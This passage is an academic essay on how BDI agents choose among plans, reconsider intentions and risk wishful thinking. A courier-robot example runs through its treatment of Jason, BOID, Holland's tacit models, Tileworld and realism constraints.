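The agent works down the tree, testing only the context conditions of the plans it is currently choosing between. The courier robot therefore commits to the corridor before it checks whether any plan for handing over the sample will be applicable at the other end. When a plan fails, the agent can try an alternative lower down the tree or go back up to a higher one. If the hatch is locked and no technician answers, the corridor route has failed and only the ramp route remains, which doesn't help because the robot is already outside the laboratory.

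An ordinary BDI agent also can't consider anything outside its tree. Suppose the courier could phone a porter, at a cost of 1 minute, to ask whether the corridor is clear, and then take the better route. Its average time would be

0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 21 = 14 minutes,

and it would never take longer than 21. This is better than always taking either route. But no selection function can choose the phone call if nobody has written a plan for it.

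Jason does report some gaps in a plan library. When a goal fails because no plan has a matching trigger, Jason labels the error "no_relevant". If plans match but none of their conditions holds, it labels the error "no_applicable". The missing phone call causes neither error, because the courier always has the ramp. Someone reading the error log would have no reason to think the library lacked anything.

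### Plans inside plans

A programmer usually writes the plans as a flat list, and only matching names link them into a tree. The plan model of Bordini and colleagues, which requires every plan to have an explicit goal, also lets the programmer put plans inside other plans. In this *encapsulated* model, a plan has the usual parts and a *goal condition*, which becomes true when the agent has achieved the goal. A plan can also contain subplans and rules for reacting to events, and the agent can use these only while it is carrying out the outer plan.

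The interpreter checks the goal conditions at the start of every cycle. If a condition holds, the interpreter drops the corresponding plan and any subplans the agent was carrying out for it.

When a subgoal comes up, the interpreter looks for plans inside the current intention before it looks in the main library, and an inner plan takes precedence over an outer one. The programmer could therefore put the corridor plan inside a plan for urgent samples, and the ramp plan inside a plan for routine ones. Readers of the program would then see that she meant the corridor for urgent trips, which the flat list didn't show. They still couldn't see how much risk of lateness she thought was acceptable on an urgent trip.

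Bordini and colleagues built this model into Jason and ASTRA, another language in the AgentSpeak family. They tested both on the contract net protocol, in which one agent announces a task, others bid for it or decline, and the first agent awards a contract. In the Jason test, one agent ran many of these negotiations at once with eleven others. Running time grew in proportion to the number of negotiations, and the extended Jason was faster than the ordinary version.

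Bordini and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. With ordinary Jason, the first agent started receiving bids while it was still announcing the task, and it wasted time considering plans for handling them that couldn't apply yet. It also had to search through its intentions to make sure it didn't award the same contract twice. The extended version of ASTRA also outperformed ordinary ASTRA, even though the two programs were almost identical apart from the nesting. Bordini and colleagues concede that the improvement in Jason may be specific to this application. A single protocol is also weak evidence about speed in general. They think the main advantage is the explicit link between an agent's long-term goals and its reactions.

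### Comparing plans before choosing

The simplest alternative to using file order is to give each plan a priority number. Jadex, another BDI platform, does this and picks the applicable plan with the highest priority. According to *Chapter 8. Plans* of the Jadex user guide, the default priority is 0, and plans with equal priority go in order of appearance. If a programmer sets no priorities, Jadex therefore still chooses among applicable plans by the order in which they were written.

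A fixed priority can't reflect how likely a plan is to succeed. To account for that, programmers using Jason can attach numbers to a plan's label, such as the chance of success and expected payoff in Bordini and Hübner's example. Jason doesn't use these numbers automatically, so the programmer has to replace the default selection function with a new one written in Java. *Class Agent*, a page of Jason's technical reference, lists the default function as `selectOption`.

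For the courier, the new function could compare expected payoffs. Let u(t) be the value of a delivery that takes t minutes, with u(10) = 1 and u(45) = 0. Then

- the corridor is worth 0.7 × u(10) + 0.3 × u(45) = 0.7
- the ramp is worth u(20).

The robot chooses the corridor if u(20) is below 0.7, that is, if a 20-minute delivery is worth less than 70% as much as a 10-minute one. A list of goals in order of priority could not express this rate of exchange. Someone still has to choose the number, but once it is in the program, the robot's owners can read it and disagree with it.

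Alternatively, the agent could learn from experience which plan to choose. In reinforcement learning, as Agiollo and Omicini describe it, a program receives rewards for good actions and penalties for bad ones, and uses them to estimate which plans are best. The result depends heavily on what earns the reward:

- If the courier earned a reward for every delivery, it would learn nothing about which route to take, because both routes always end in a delivery.
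- If it earned a reward only for deliveries within 30 minutes, it would soon learn to prefer the ramp.
- If it lost a point for every minute, it would have to detect a difference of half a minute between the two averages. Corridor times vary so much that this would take about 4,000 corridor trips, by the usual standard of two standard errors.

The courier also learns only about plans it tries. If it always took the first plan in the file, it would collect data on the ramp only after a failure in the corridor.

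In *GROVE*, Leask's doctoral thesis, the agent compares complete courses of action instead of single plans. The agent uses its goal-plan trees to work out the sequences of steps that would achieve each goal. It then combines the sequences for different goals in every possible order, discards the combinations it couldn't carry out, and ranks the rest by preference.

Leask's example is a Mars rover that is on its way to collect several rocks when it notices a new one. The rover has to work out whether it can reach the new rock, whether it has room for it, and whether including it would make the trip better overall. It may drop an intention it has already made progress on if an incompatible alternative is preferable. It should also drop an intention when it achieves the goal by accident, for example when a rock it meant to unload slips into the collection bin.

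Comparing every possible future may take too long, so Leask also proposes a version that examines only a sample of them, and states the conditions under which an agent using it still commits to a rational course of action. Under either version, a courier robot that prefers early arrival and believes that the corridor is clear would rank the 10-minute trip first, ahead of the ramp. Its preference would be on record, but the comparison would not correct its outdated belief.

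### Generating new plans

All of these methods choose among plans that somebody has already written. An agent can also construct a plan through *first-principles planning*, which means searching for a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to its goal. *Planning in BDI agents*, a survey of this work, describes how an agent with no applicable plan can use this method either to construct a new plan for the goal or to construct one that makes an existing plan applicable. For example, a courier that found both routes blocked might plan to ask a porter to move the trolley from the corridor.

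If the courier's designers added a planner that ran only in such emergencies, the planner would never run, because the ramp is always open. The robot would keep entering the corridor and never discover the phone call. To discover it, the robot would have to plan even when it already had an applicable plan, which would use the computing time that ready-made plans are meant to save. Its designers would also have to describe the phone call to the planner as an action with known effects.

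The other approach is to generate the whole library before the agent starts. Léveillé (2025), in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, does this with a tool called ATLantis. Alternating-time temporal logic describes what a group of agents can bring about whatever the other agents do. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ means that group A has a strategy that ensures φ will eventually be true. The user gives ATLantis a model of the environment and a goal in this form. ATLantis passes them to a model checker, a program that searches the model's possible states, and turns the strategy the checker finds into an AgentSpeak plan. It repeats this for every combination of things the agent might or might not know.

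Léveillé's test case is a game in which two agents have to mine a treasure together on a grid of four rows and three columns. They start in random positions and are unsure of their own location and each other's. ATLantis generated 11,025 plans for one of the agents, and the whole run took just under five minutes. The number follows from the size of the grid. What the agent knows about somebody's row is a set of rows where that player might be, and four rows give 15 such sets. Three columns give 7. For two players, that makes

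(15 × 7)² = 11,025.

Each plan covers exactly one of these states of knowledge, so only one plan is ever applicable and the order of the plans in the file no longer matters.

The model checker now chooses the strategy. If several strategies achieve the goal, it returns one without comparing them. In the test game, one agent wasted a turn because its plan included a move in a direction it couldn't go. Léveillé points out that finding the best strategy would require a measure of "best", which would differ between environments. The generated plans also lose the stability that Bratman valued in intentions, because each plan begins by dropping all the agent's previous intentions. The method requires an accurate model of the environment, and chance can play no part in that environment once the agents start to act. Léveillé has tried the method only on this game.

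Léveillé's treatment of uncertainty could again allow the courier robot to gamble on the corridor. Suppose the goal includes the 30-minute deadline and the robot doesn't know whether the corridor is clear. On Léveillé's definition, a goal is achievable if the agent has a successful strategy in each of the situations it can't tell apart, even if these strategies differ, and any of them counts as valid. Taking the corridor meets the deadline when the corridor is clear, so it could count as a valid strategy even though the robot doesn't know whether it is clear. A stricter definition, requiring a single strategy to succeed in every situation the robot can't rule out, would leave only the ramp.

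## When does an agent pursue the wanted outcome without weighing alternatives?

The courier robot enters the corridor because that plan comes first in its file, and the program does not compute where the ramp would have led. John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms, gave a general account of such behaviour in *Hidden Order* (1995), a book about adaptive systems, from immune systems to cities.

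### Two kinds of internal model

Holland held that every adaptive system has an internal model of its surroundings, by which he meant any structure in the system from which an observer could infer something about those surroundings. A *tacit internal model* prescribes a current action, under an "implicit prediction of some desired future state". An *overt internal model* lets the system explore alternatives internally before it acts, which Holland called lookahead. A chess player uses an overt model when she tries out several moves in her head before touching a piece.

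Holland's bacterium, which swims up a chemical gradient towards food, has a tacit internal model. The American Society for Microbiology's *Chemotaxis* describes how *E. coli* does this. The cell swims by rotating filaments called flagella. It holds its course while they turn counterclockwise, and it tumbles and sets off in a new direction when they turn clockwise. Receptors in its membrane detect the chemical, and the cell tumbles less often while it is heading towards the source, so it gradually drifts that way. It never compares where two headings would take it. An observer infers from this mechanism the prediction that food lies up the gradient.

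Observers can mistake the reason for an agent's behavior. According to UC San Diego's *Quantitative Biology Opens Trail to Ecological Exploration, Evolutionary Prediction*, biologists long thought that certain chemicals attracted bacteria because they were good nutrients. Terence Hwa's team found that the strongest attractants were poor nutrients, and that they attracted bacteria most when present in low doses alongside good nutrients. They work more as signals of food than as food. Similarly, someone who watches the courier take the corridor might conclude that its programmer valued speed above punctuality, when the programmer had just happened to write that plan first.

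In a review of Holland's work, Forrest and Mitchell (2016) also connect the distinction with learning. They describe tacit models as developing over evolutionary time, as in bacteria, and explicit models as developing within a single lifetime. But a program can learn a model within its lifetime and still use it without looking ahead. A robot could learn from last week's trips to prefer the corridor, and then take it every time. In the courier example, "tacit" therefore means only that the robot acts on a prediction without exploring alternatives, however it learned to make that prediction.

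### How a stored plan works as a tacit model

A programmer writes the corridor plan because she predicts that driving through the corridor will get the sample to the laboratory. The plan has a trigger, a context condition and a body, but none of these records her prediction, how long the drive should take or how often it fails. When the trigger matches and the condition holds, the interpreter executes the body. The robot acts as though the prediction were true, and it cannot examine or doubt the prediction because it has no representation of it. The plan therefore fits Holland's definition, since it prescribes an action now because somebody expected that action to lead to a desired state.

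This also explains how a plan can favour the wanted outcome. The programmer wrote the corridor plan for a trip on which the corridor is clear. Driving in can also lead to an obstruction and an arrival at minute 45, but the program handles that in a separate plan, which only a failure can trigger. The possible obstruction therefore has no influence on the agent's choice until it happens. This can occur even if the programmer wasn't optimistic. She may have known about the obstructions on 3 trips in 10 and written a careful recovery plan for them.

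Bratman and his colleagues treat the recipes in an agent's library as beliefs about which actions produce which effects. If they are right, there is an objection to the argument here, because the prediction is explicit after all. Their account seems to fit a person who knows a recipe. Someone who believes that the corridor leads to the laboratory can usually also say roughly how long the walk takes and whether the corridor is ever blocked, but an ordinary interpreter can only match the plan and execute it. The objection would be stronger if a programmer attached the missing numbers to the plan and wrote a selection function that used them.

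The robot may even have the missing information and not use it. Riegler's *The Role of Anticipation in Cognition* cites an observation that a python holding its prey in its coils searches for it by smell alone, even though the snake must have plenty of bodily information about where the prey is. Similarly, the robot could keep a complete log of past trips, with obstructions on 3 in every 10, and the log would not affect its route because neither plan's context condition tests it.

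It helps to ask who did the predicting, and when. Rovatsos, in *Anticipatory Artificial Intelligence*, separates the anticipation that designers do while they build a system from any anticipation the system does while it runs. In the courier's case, the programmer did all of it on the day she wrote the plans. Suppose the corridor was clear on 9 trips in 10 at that time. Its average was then

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 45 = 13.5 minutes,

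and putting it first was easy to defend if an occasional late sample did little harm. Suppose building work later leaves it clear on only 3 trips in 10. The average rises to

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 45 = 34.5 minutes,

but the robot still enters the corridor whenever its records list the corridor as clear. Rovatsos suggests that designers tend to stop predicting what a system will do once they think its model of the world is correct, and he warns that this could be dangerous. He offers this as a hypothesis, without measurements, though the courier's programmer would have found it an easy mistake to make.

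Holland wanted rules to lose influence when their predictions failed. His *learning classifier systems* consist of if-then rules, like a plan library, but the rules compete and each has a strength. As Forrest and Mitchell explain, a rule that earns a reward passes part of it back to the rules that set up the conditions for its success. For example, if "drive through the corridor" earned a reward, "go to the corridor door" would get a share. Rules that don't lead to rewards become weaker, and a genetic algorithm recombines successful rules into new ones. Holland compared a strong rule to a well-validated hypothesis. Plans in an ordinary BDI library have no strength, so the corridor plan can stay first in the file even after it fails.

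### Anticipation without a model

Researchers who study anticipation make a similar distinction. *On strong anticipation* (Stepp and Turvey, 2009) discusses Daniel Dubois's version, in which anticipation is *weak* if a system produces it by running internal simulations on a model, and *strong* if it arises from regularities in the way the system ordinarily works. On these definitions, the chess player's anticipation is weak and the bacterium's is strong. The terms do not refer to how accurate the anticipation is.

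Riegler's best example of strong anticipation is the greylag goose. When an egg rolls out of the nest, the goose rolls it back with her bill, correcting for bumps in the ground. If an experimenter takes the egg away halfway, she continues the movement until her bill reaches the edge of the nest. The behaviour anticipates the egg's return, and it serves geese well because eggs do fall out of nests and experimenters rarely take them. Riegler attributes it to *canalization*, meaning that an animal's own organisation forces its behaviour along a particular path.

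Riegler says the goose has no internal model, whereas Holland would say she has a tacit one. They disagree mostly about what "model" means. On both accounts the goose doesn't compare possible futures, and neither does the courier.

Riegler also makes a stronger claim, that people don't depend on internal models either. He cites an experiment by the psychologist Abraham Luchins, who asked people to measure out a quantity of water using three jugs. They found a procedure that worked for the first two problems, kept applying it to later ones, and overlooked much simpler solutions. Riegler argues that if they had been working from a model, they could easily have consulted it and found the better answer. He also appeals to the *frame problem*. Even a simple action has so many consequences that an agent working through them all would never act, and sorting the relevant from the irrelevant only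 adds to the work.

Neither argument seems strong enough. Luchins showed that people didn't consult a model, but they may still have had one. Someone with a map in her pocket may still walk home by the usual route. The frame problem rules out working through every consequence, but programs can still look ahead within a limited domain. The Go-playing program AlphaGo did so when it judged a move by the positions likely to follow.

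Luchins's result still matters when inspecting a BDI agent, because an agent that can compare alternatives may instead repeat the first thing that worked. Finding a planner in its program therefore doesn't show that the agent planned on a given occasion.

### Where the courier differs from the goose

Unlike the goose, the courier can have a declarative goal. If someone takes the sample off the tray halfway through the trip, a courier with such a goal can notice that driving on is now pointless. It still hasn't compared the routes, but it can find out that a prediction has failed.

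The courier's beliefs are explicit too. *Grounding cognition*, a paper on control mechanisms in living things, describes bacteria as applying built-in norms directly to their measurements, though it adds that some cyanobacteria rely on internal models. The courier instead stores an entry that the corridor is clear, which a person can read and a message from a porter can correct. After a correction, the robot takes the ramp without anybody having edited a plan. The assumption that the corridor is clear is therefore on record, but the judgement that a corridor listed as clear is worth the risk remains tacit.

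Some BDI agents also look ahead. Leask's agent ranks whole courses of action, and a PRS programmer can write procedures that choose among other procedures. Holland's distinction therefore applies better to single decisions than to BDI agents as a class. A courier might compare its routes in detail but, on arrival, always try the hatch first because that plan comes first in the file.

### What changes when the agent compares

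An agent that compares needs a prediction for each route and a way of ranking the predictions. Either of these can change the courier's choice:

| How the courier decides | Corridor | Ramp | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first applicable plan | Not calculated | Not calculated | Corridor |
| Compares times, treating the corridor as certainly clear | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | Corridor |
| Compares average times | 20.5 minutes | 20 minutes | Ramp |
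| Compares chances of arriving within 30 minutes | 70% | 100% | Ramp |

A courier that compares the routes takes the ramp if it has the right odds. If it has only the entry "corridor clear", it makes the same choice as the courier that doesn't compare routes, even though it looks ahead.

The comparison of averages favours the ramp by only half a minute, so a small change in the odds reverses it. If p is the probability that the corridor is clear, the corridor's average time is

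10p + 45(1 − p) = 45 − 35p.

The corridor's average time falls below 20 minutes when p is more than 5/7, or about 71%. If the corridor were clear on 3 trips in 4, the average would be 18.75 minutes. A courier that minimised its average time would then choose the corridor and be late on 1 trip in 4, even though it had weighed the alternatives properly. Its owners might object, but they would know to object to the program's instruction to minimise the average.

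An agent can also compare alternatives without predicting what will happen. Suppose the courier stores one number for each route, the share of past trips that arrived on time, and picks the route with the higher number. The ramp's number is 1 and the corridor's is 0.7, so it takes the ramp. Researchers who study adaptive behaviour call this *payoff anticipation*, because the agent predicts only the payoff of each action. If the laboratory then extends the deadline to 45 minutes, both routes will always be on time, but the courier's number for the corridor will still be 0.7. It will keep taking the ramp and never make the corridor trips that would correct the number. A courier that stored travel times could recalculate immediately.

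Agents that do predict what will happen can also miss possibilities. Riegler describes a dog that sees a hare disappear behind a rock and waits for it on the other side, without anticipating that the hare might leave through a tunnel. Rovatsos points out that a search program considers only the transitions in its description of the problem. If the programmer moves the hopeful prediction from the plan to the map, by listing the corridor as a 10-minute link with no possibility of obstruction, every future the courier's planner examines will include a clear corridor.

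AlphaGo also depended on such assumptions. It first learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions in games between people, then played millions of games against itself. Its designers assumed that the human games were representative of expert play and that the program's own games covered most of the situations likely to come up. AlphaGo looked ahead through possible moves, but it could not check these assumptions. For Rovatsos, how designers limit the futures a program considers is central to such systems, because the program makes the predictions in their place.

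Current robots that learn to predict their surroundings have designs that look either tacit or overt. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) separates *integrated* models from *explicit predictive planners*. An integrated model fuses prediction with the part that produces actions, and the predicted future may never appear separately while the robot is working. An explicit planner outputs an intermediate result, such as a picture of a subgoal or a sequence of waypoints, for another component to carry out. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), explicit models make counterfactual reasoning possible, which means asking what would happen under a different action.

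A prediction that people can see is easier to check, but it may be the only one the robot made. A robot could generate a picture of the sample arriving by the corridor and steer by that picture without predicting a trip by the ramp. Holland's overt model requires exploring alternatives, so an inspector would also have to ask what other futures the robot generated and why it rejected them.

### The case for not weighing

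Expecting an agent to weigh every alternative would be unreasonable. In Riegler's example, a problem takes 10 decisions in a row, with 100 possible actions at each. This makes 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) proposed a design in which an agent's existing intentions limit the options it considers. A *filter* checks whether each new option is compatible with those intentions. The agent deliberates about compatible options and normally drops incompatible ones without weighing them. An *override* is a set of conditions under which the agent considers an incompatible option anyway and reconsiders its earlier decision.

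Suppose the courier is on its way to the corridor. A request to pick up an empty tray beside its route is compatible with its intention, so the robot considers it. A request to fetch a second sample from the far end of the building would make the first one late, so the filter removes it. A fire alarm also conflicts with the delivery, but the programmer has supplied an override for it, so the robot stops and deliberates. The filter also removes the ramp, because the robot has committed to the corridor and can't take both routes at once.

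Meyer and colleagues note that the filter is less simple than it looks, because some options conflict only with beliefs that the agent would give up if it accepted those options. The courier robot may believe that it will reach the laboratory at minute 10. A request to stop for 2 minutes at the pharmacy contradicts that belief, but the belief depends on the robot's present plan. If the robot accepted the request, it would expect to arrive at minute 12, and the conflict would disappear. A crude filter would reject the request when it should let it through.

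Overrides can also introduce a hidden bias. Suppose the courier is heading for the ramp, and the programmer has written an override that reopens the choice of route when someone reports that the corridor is clear, but none for reports that porters are moving trolleys there. The robot can then switch to the corridor but never away from it. The override looks sensible on its own, and a reader of the program would notice the imbalance only by thinking of the missing one.

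The argument from limited resources is a good one, but it mainly justifies not reconsidering a decision that has already been weighed. The woman who has settled on attending a meeting can ignore other ways of spending the afternoon because she has already chosen among them. The courier robot's filter protects its intention to take the corridor in the same way, although the robot did not choose the corridor over the ramp for any reason.

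A defender of plan libraries could reply that the programmer weighed the alternatives in advance, with all the time she needed, and that the robot can use her conclusion without repeating the work. This is probably the best defence of ready-made plans, and it often holds. But it assumes that she actually compared the routes, and the code doesn't show whether she did.

The courier would also save very little by not comparing. Once the robot has the odds and the travel times, working out the averages takes a few multiplications, while a wrong choice can delay it by 25 minutes. Collecting the odds takes more work, because somebody has to record how often the corridor is blocked. Rosie, the repair robot, had more reason not to deliberate, because her choice was complicated and little depended on it.

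### Bold and cautious agents

An agent that relies on its intentions still has to reconsider them sometimes, and how often it should do so is partly a question for experiment. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world to study this question, which they describe in *Introducing the Tileworld*. A robot moves about a grid that changes unpredictably, scoring points by pushing tiles into holes that appear and disappear. Experimenters can adjust the robot's strategy for controlling its own reasoning, as well as features of the world, such as how fast it changes. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best strategy would depend heavily on the robot's surroundings.

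*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compares *bold* agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with *cautious* agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. The agents were tested in a simplified Tileworld, where they scored by reaching holes. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed fast.

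A small invented calculation shows why. Suppose an agent's target is 10 steps away, and stopping to reconsider takes a fifth as long as a step. At each step there is a fixed chance that the target disappears. The bold agent always walks all 10 steps. The cautious agent checks after each step, and gives up as soon as the target has gone. The table gives the average time that each needs per success, counted in steps:

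| Chance that the target disappears at each step | Trips that succeed | Bold agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 11.1 | 12.7 |
| 10% | 35% | 28.7 | 22.4 |

In the slow world, the cautious agent spends more time checking than it saves. In the fast world, most holes disappear before either agent reaches them, and the bold agent wastes many steps walking towards holes that no longer exist. The result also depends on how long checking takes. If each check took as long as a step, the bold agent would win in both worlds.

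The Tileworld's designers later repeated and extended Kinny and Georgeff's experiments in a fuller version of the world, and again found that the environment significantly affected how much filtering helped. An agent's performance in such experiments also varies with how much it can observe and how reliably its actions work.

An agent with a fixed degree of boldness will do badly if its surroundings speed up or slow down. Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge therefore proposed letting a BDI agent choose its own policy for reconsidering its intentions while it runs, so that it deliberates when that is likely to be worth the time and otherwise acts. Ideally, an agent would deliberate whenever, and only when, doing so would change its intentions. It can't know this without deliberating, so in practice it has to estimate.

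Reconsidering more often wouldn't help the courier before it reaches the obstruction. If it reconsidered after every metre on the way to the corridor, it would find the same two applicable plans and the same belief each time, and would take the first plan in the file. Since deliberation never changes its intention, the ideal policy for this courier is not to deliberate at all, but it could follow that policy perfectly and still miss 3 deadlines in 10. The Tileworld experiments are about when an agent should reopen a choice, so they don't address the courier's bias, which is in how it chooses.

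Simulation can still help to find such a bias, because an experimenter can repeat a trip thousands of times with everything else held fixed. She could set the corridor to be clear on 90% of trips, give the robot that figure, and then lower both the actual rate and the figure step by step to 10%. A courier that minimised its average time would switch to the ramp just below 72%. The courier that takes the first applicable plan would keep entering the corridor even at 10%, as long as its records still listed the corridor as clear. That would be good evidence that the odds do not affect its choice.

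This works only for quantities that the experimenter thought to include. In the Tileworld, points are the whole objective, so an agent has nothing else to neglect. A simulated hospital that left out sleeping patients would never show that the robot wakes them. A biased agent can also perform so well that the experimenter has no reason to ask why it chose its plan. If the simulated corridor were nearly always clear and early samples earned extra points, the courier that took the first plan in the file would score as well as one that compared the routes, and do less computing.

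## Can what an agent wants change what it believes?

*Wishful thinking* means believing that something is true, or more probable, because one wants it to be. The courier robot believes that the corridor is clear because it was clear on an earlier trip, so its belief may be out of date but isn't wishful. A wishful courier would believe the corridor is clear because that would allow an early delivery, and it could believe this even without an earlier trip as evidence.

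### Realism in the logics

The logics of Cohen and Levesque and of Rao and Georgeff represent an agent's beliefs by a set B of worlds that it considers possible, and its goals by a set G of worlds that fit what it has chosen to pursue. The agent believes φ if φ is true in every world in B, and has φ as a goal if φ is true in every world in G. A *realism* constraint restricts how the two sets can be related.

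Cohen and Levesque require every world in G to be in B as well. If the robot believes that the corridor is blocked, then the corridor is blocked in every world in B, and so in every world in G. The robot therefore can't choose a future in which it drives straight through. A drawback of this rule is that whatever the agent believes also becomes a goal in a weak sense, which is why the dental patient "preferred" a future with pain.

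Rao and Georgeff's worlds are trees that branch into possible futures. Under their *strong realism*, every world in B must contain a world in G, which is the same tree with some branches removed. An agent can then have a goal only if it believes it can achieve that goal, but it doesn't have to want everything it believes. *Weak realism* requires only that B and G share at least one world, so it rules out only the goals that the agent believes it can't achieve.

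The constraints give different answers if the robot doesn't know whether the corridor is clear and considers aiming for a 10-minute delivery:

| Constraint | Condition on worlds | What it forbids | The 10-minute goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism (Cohen and Levesque) | Every world in G is in B | Choosing a future the agent thinks impossible | Allowed |
| Strong realism | Every world in B contains a world in G | Having a goal without believing it achievable | Forbidden |
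| Weak realism | B and G share a world | Having a goal the agent believes impossible | Allowed |

Only strong realism keeps the courier from aiming for minute 10 just because it hopes the corridor will be clear. Strong realism is also so strict that someone who applies for a job without knowing whether the job has already been filled would violate it.

All three constraints apply to the beliefs and goals an agent has at a single moment, regardless of how it formed the beliefs. The robot would satisfy all three even if it believed the corridor was clear only because it wanted to deliver early. Weak realism also doesn't determine whether the goal or the belief should change when the two conflict. It forbids having φ as a goal while believing φ false, so a robot that wants a clear corridor and sees a barrier can comply by giving up either the goal or the belief that the corridor is blocked.

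### Which attitude gives way?

In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) made whether an agent's wants can change its beliefs part of the agent's design. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and the agent has a component for each. Each component is a list of rules of the form "if a, then w". The agent also has observations, which no rule can override. When two components lead to contradictory conclusions, the agent keeps the conclusion from the component that comes earlier in its order.

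The four components can be ordered in 24 ways, and Broersen and colleagues call the six that put beliefs first *realistic*. The order of the other three determines the agent's type. A *selfish* agent puts desires before obligations, and a *social* agent does the reverse. A *simple-minded* or stable agent puts its earlier intentions before both, so if it intends to go to the cinema and then finds it ought to visit its mother, it goes to the cinema unless it reconsiders.

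Broersen and colleagues set the other 18 orders aside, partly because the logician Richmond Thomason argued that beliefs must override desires to prevent wishful thinking. *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) repeats his example. Someone thinks it is going to rain, believes that rain will make her wet, and would like to stay dry. She has to conclude that she will get wet. If her wish overrode that conclusion, she would have no reason to take an umbrella.

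Some conflicts between beliefs and desires are only apparent. A person can believe that her fence is white and want it to be green without wishful thinking, because the belief is about now and the desire is about later, and she can paint the fence. The courier robot's desire for a clear corridor is harmless if it means "clear in five minutes", since the robot could ask a porter to move the obstruction. But an entry such as `blocked(corridor)` doesn't specify a time, so the programmer has to keep track of whether it refers to now or later.

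A BOID agent collects its conclusions in a set called an *extension*. Each rule has a number, and in a realistic agent every belief rule has a lower number than any other rule. The agent builds the extension as follows:

1. Start with the observations.
2. Find the applicable rules. "If a, then w" is applicable if a is in the set and the negation of w is not.
3. Apply the applicable rule with the lowest number, adding w and whatever follows from it logically.
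4. Repeat until no rule adds anything.

On a literal reading of the 2001 definition, a rule remains applicable after the agent has added the rule's conclusion, so the rule with the lowest number would block the others forever. Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, add the condition that the conclusion must be new. They also reverse the numbering, so the rule with the highest number comes first.

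Suppose the robot observes a barrier. It has a belief rule, "if there is a barrier, then the corridor is blocked", and a desire rule with no condition, "the corridor is not blocked".

| | Beliefs first | Desires first |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | barrier | barrier |
| After one rule | barrier, blocked | barrier, not blocked |
| The other rule | The desire rule can't apply, because "blocked" is in the set | The belief rule can't apply, because "not blocked" is in the set |

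The robot that puts desires first still has the barrier on record, but it fails to draw a conclusion that it would normally draw. It hasn't misread its sensors or deleted a belief, so an inspector who checked each entry in turn could easily overlook the missing conclusion. In a similar example from Broersen and colleagues, an agent wants a long vacation but can't get time off work, and believes that it can't take a vacation without time off. If desires come first, the agent's extension contains both "vacation" and "no time off".

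BOID sends the conclusions of every component back to the belief component, so that the agent can consider the effects of an action before committing to it. But this loop can also lead the agent to base further beliefs on a wish. If the robot has the belief rule "if the corridor is not blocked, arrival is at minute 10", the version that puts desires first will also conclude that it will arrive at minute 10.

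Putting beliefs first doesn't prevent this when the agent has no relevant belief. If the robot hasn't observed the corridor, no belief rule contradicts the desire, so even a realistic agent adds "not blocked" and then "arrival at minute 10". The extension is meant as a set of goals, in which "not blocked" is something to bring about. But it doesn't record which component each formula came from, so a planner that received it could take the clear corridor as a fact. Labels like the ones Jason attaches to beliefs would help.

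Desires can also decide between conflicting beliefs. If several rules have the same number, the agent builds a separate extension for each choice and then selects one. Suppose the robot sees a barrier, but a porter has sent a message that the corridor is clear, and the two belief rules rank equally. One extension contains "blocked". The other contains "not blocked" and also the early delivery that the robot desires when the corridor is clear. Broersen and colleagues list several ways to select an extension and say that all of them have drawbacks. One way is to prefer the extension with more desires. The robot would then believe the corridor is clear because that extension includes the early delivery, even though its beliefs are supposed to take priority over its desires. They also mention a better way to resolve such a conflict, which is to make another observation.

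The 2005 paper defines realism by comparing two runs of an agent's reasoning, without relying on any order of components. The first run reaches an extension, and the second repeats the reasoning without some or all of the desires that contributed to that extension. In the simple case where each run has one result, the agent is *a priori realistic* if every belief rule it used in the second run was also used in the first. Adding a desire may therefore lead the agent to apply more belief rules, but it must not stop the agent from applying any. The courier that puts desires first fails because it applies "if there is a barrier, then the corridor is blocked" only when the desire is absent. Tests that vary only what an agent wants use the same comparison.

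This definition still fails to exclude some hopeful agents. Suppose the robot believes that its battery will last the shift and that an extra delivery would drain the battery, but wants to make the delivery. It may accept the delivery and still believe that the battery will last. In the run without the desire, the robot doesn't use its belief about draining, so the definition doesn't count that belief as switched off.

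### A constraint for wishful thinkers

Lorini (2021), in *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*, shows how a logic could describe a wishful thinker. His agents rank possible worlds twice, by plausibility and by desirability. An agent believes φ if φ is true in all the most plausible worlds. It *strongly desires* φ if every world where φ is true is more desirable than every world where φ is false. The wishful-thinking constraint ties the two rankings together:

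Best_P ⊆ Best_D or Best_P ⊆ Worst_D.

In words, the most plausible worlds must all be among the most desirable or all be among the least desirable. With SD for strong desire, it follows that

(SD φ ∧ ¬B ¬φ) → B φ.

An agent that strongly desires φ, and doesn't believe it to be false, believes it to be true.

Suppose the courier robot considers two worlds, one with the corridor clear and one with it blocked, and the clear one is more desirable. Without any information, an unbiased robot would rank them as equally plausible and believe neither. The constraint doesn't allow that, because one world is the best and the other is the worst. The robot therefore has to believe that the corridor is clear unless it believes that it is blocked. Once it sees the barrier, only the blocked world is most plausible, which the constraint allows because that world is the least desirable. Lorini's wishful thinker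 therefore accepts bad news, whereas a BOID agent that puts desires first may not.

The constraint seems too strong when some outcomes fall between the best and the worst. Suppose the robot considers arriving at minute 10, 20 or 45, and is already on the ramp with every reason to expect minute 20. The constraint would rule out believing that it will arrive then, because minute 20 is neither the best outcome nor the worst. Lorini presents the constraint briefly, as an illustration, and leaves a detailed study for future work.

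Lorini's main logic leaves out the constraint and treats plausibility and desirability as independent, because it describes ideal rational agents and classical decision theory also separates probability from utility. He regards wishful thinking as a bias that belongs in a descriptive account of how people reason. The two rankings may still happen to agree, and the logic then can't distinguish an agent that believes the corridor is clear because it hopes so from one that has good evidence and is also pleased.

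### Planning by assuming success

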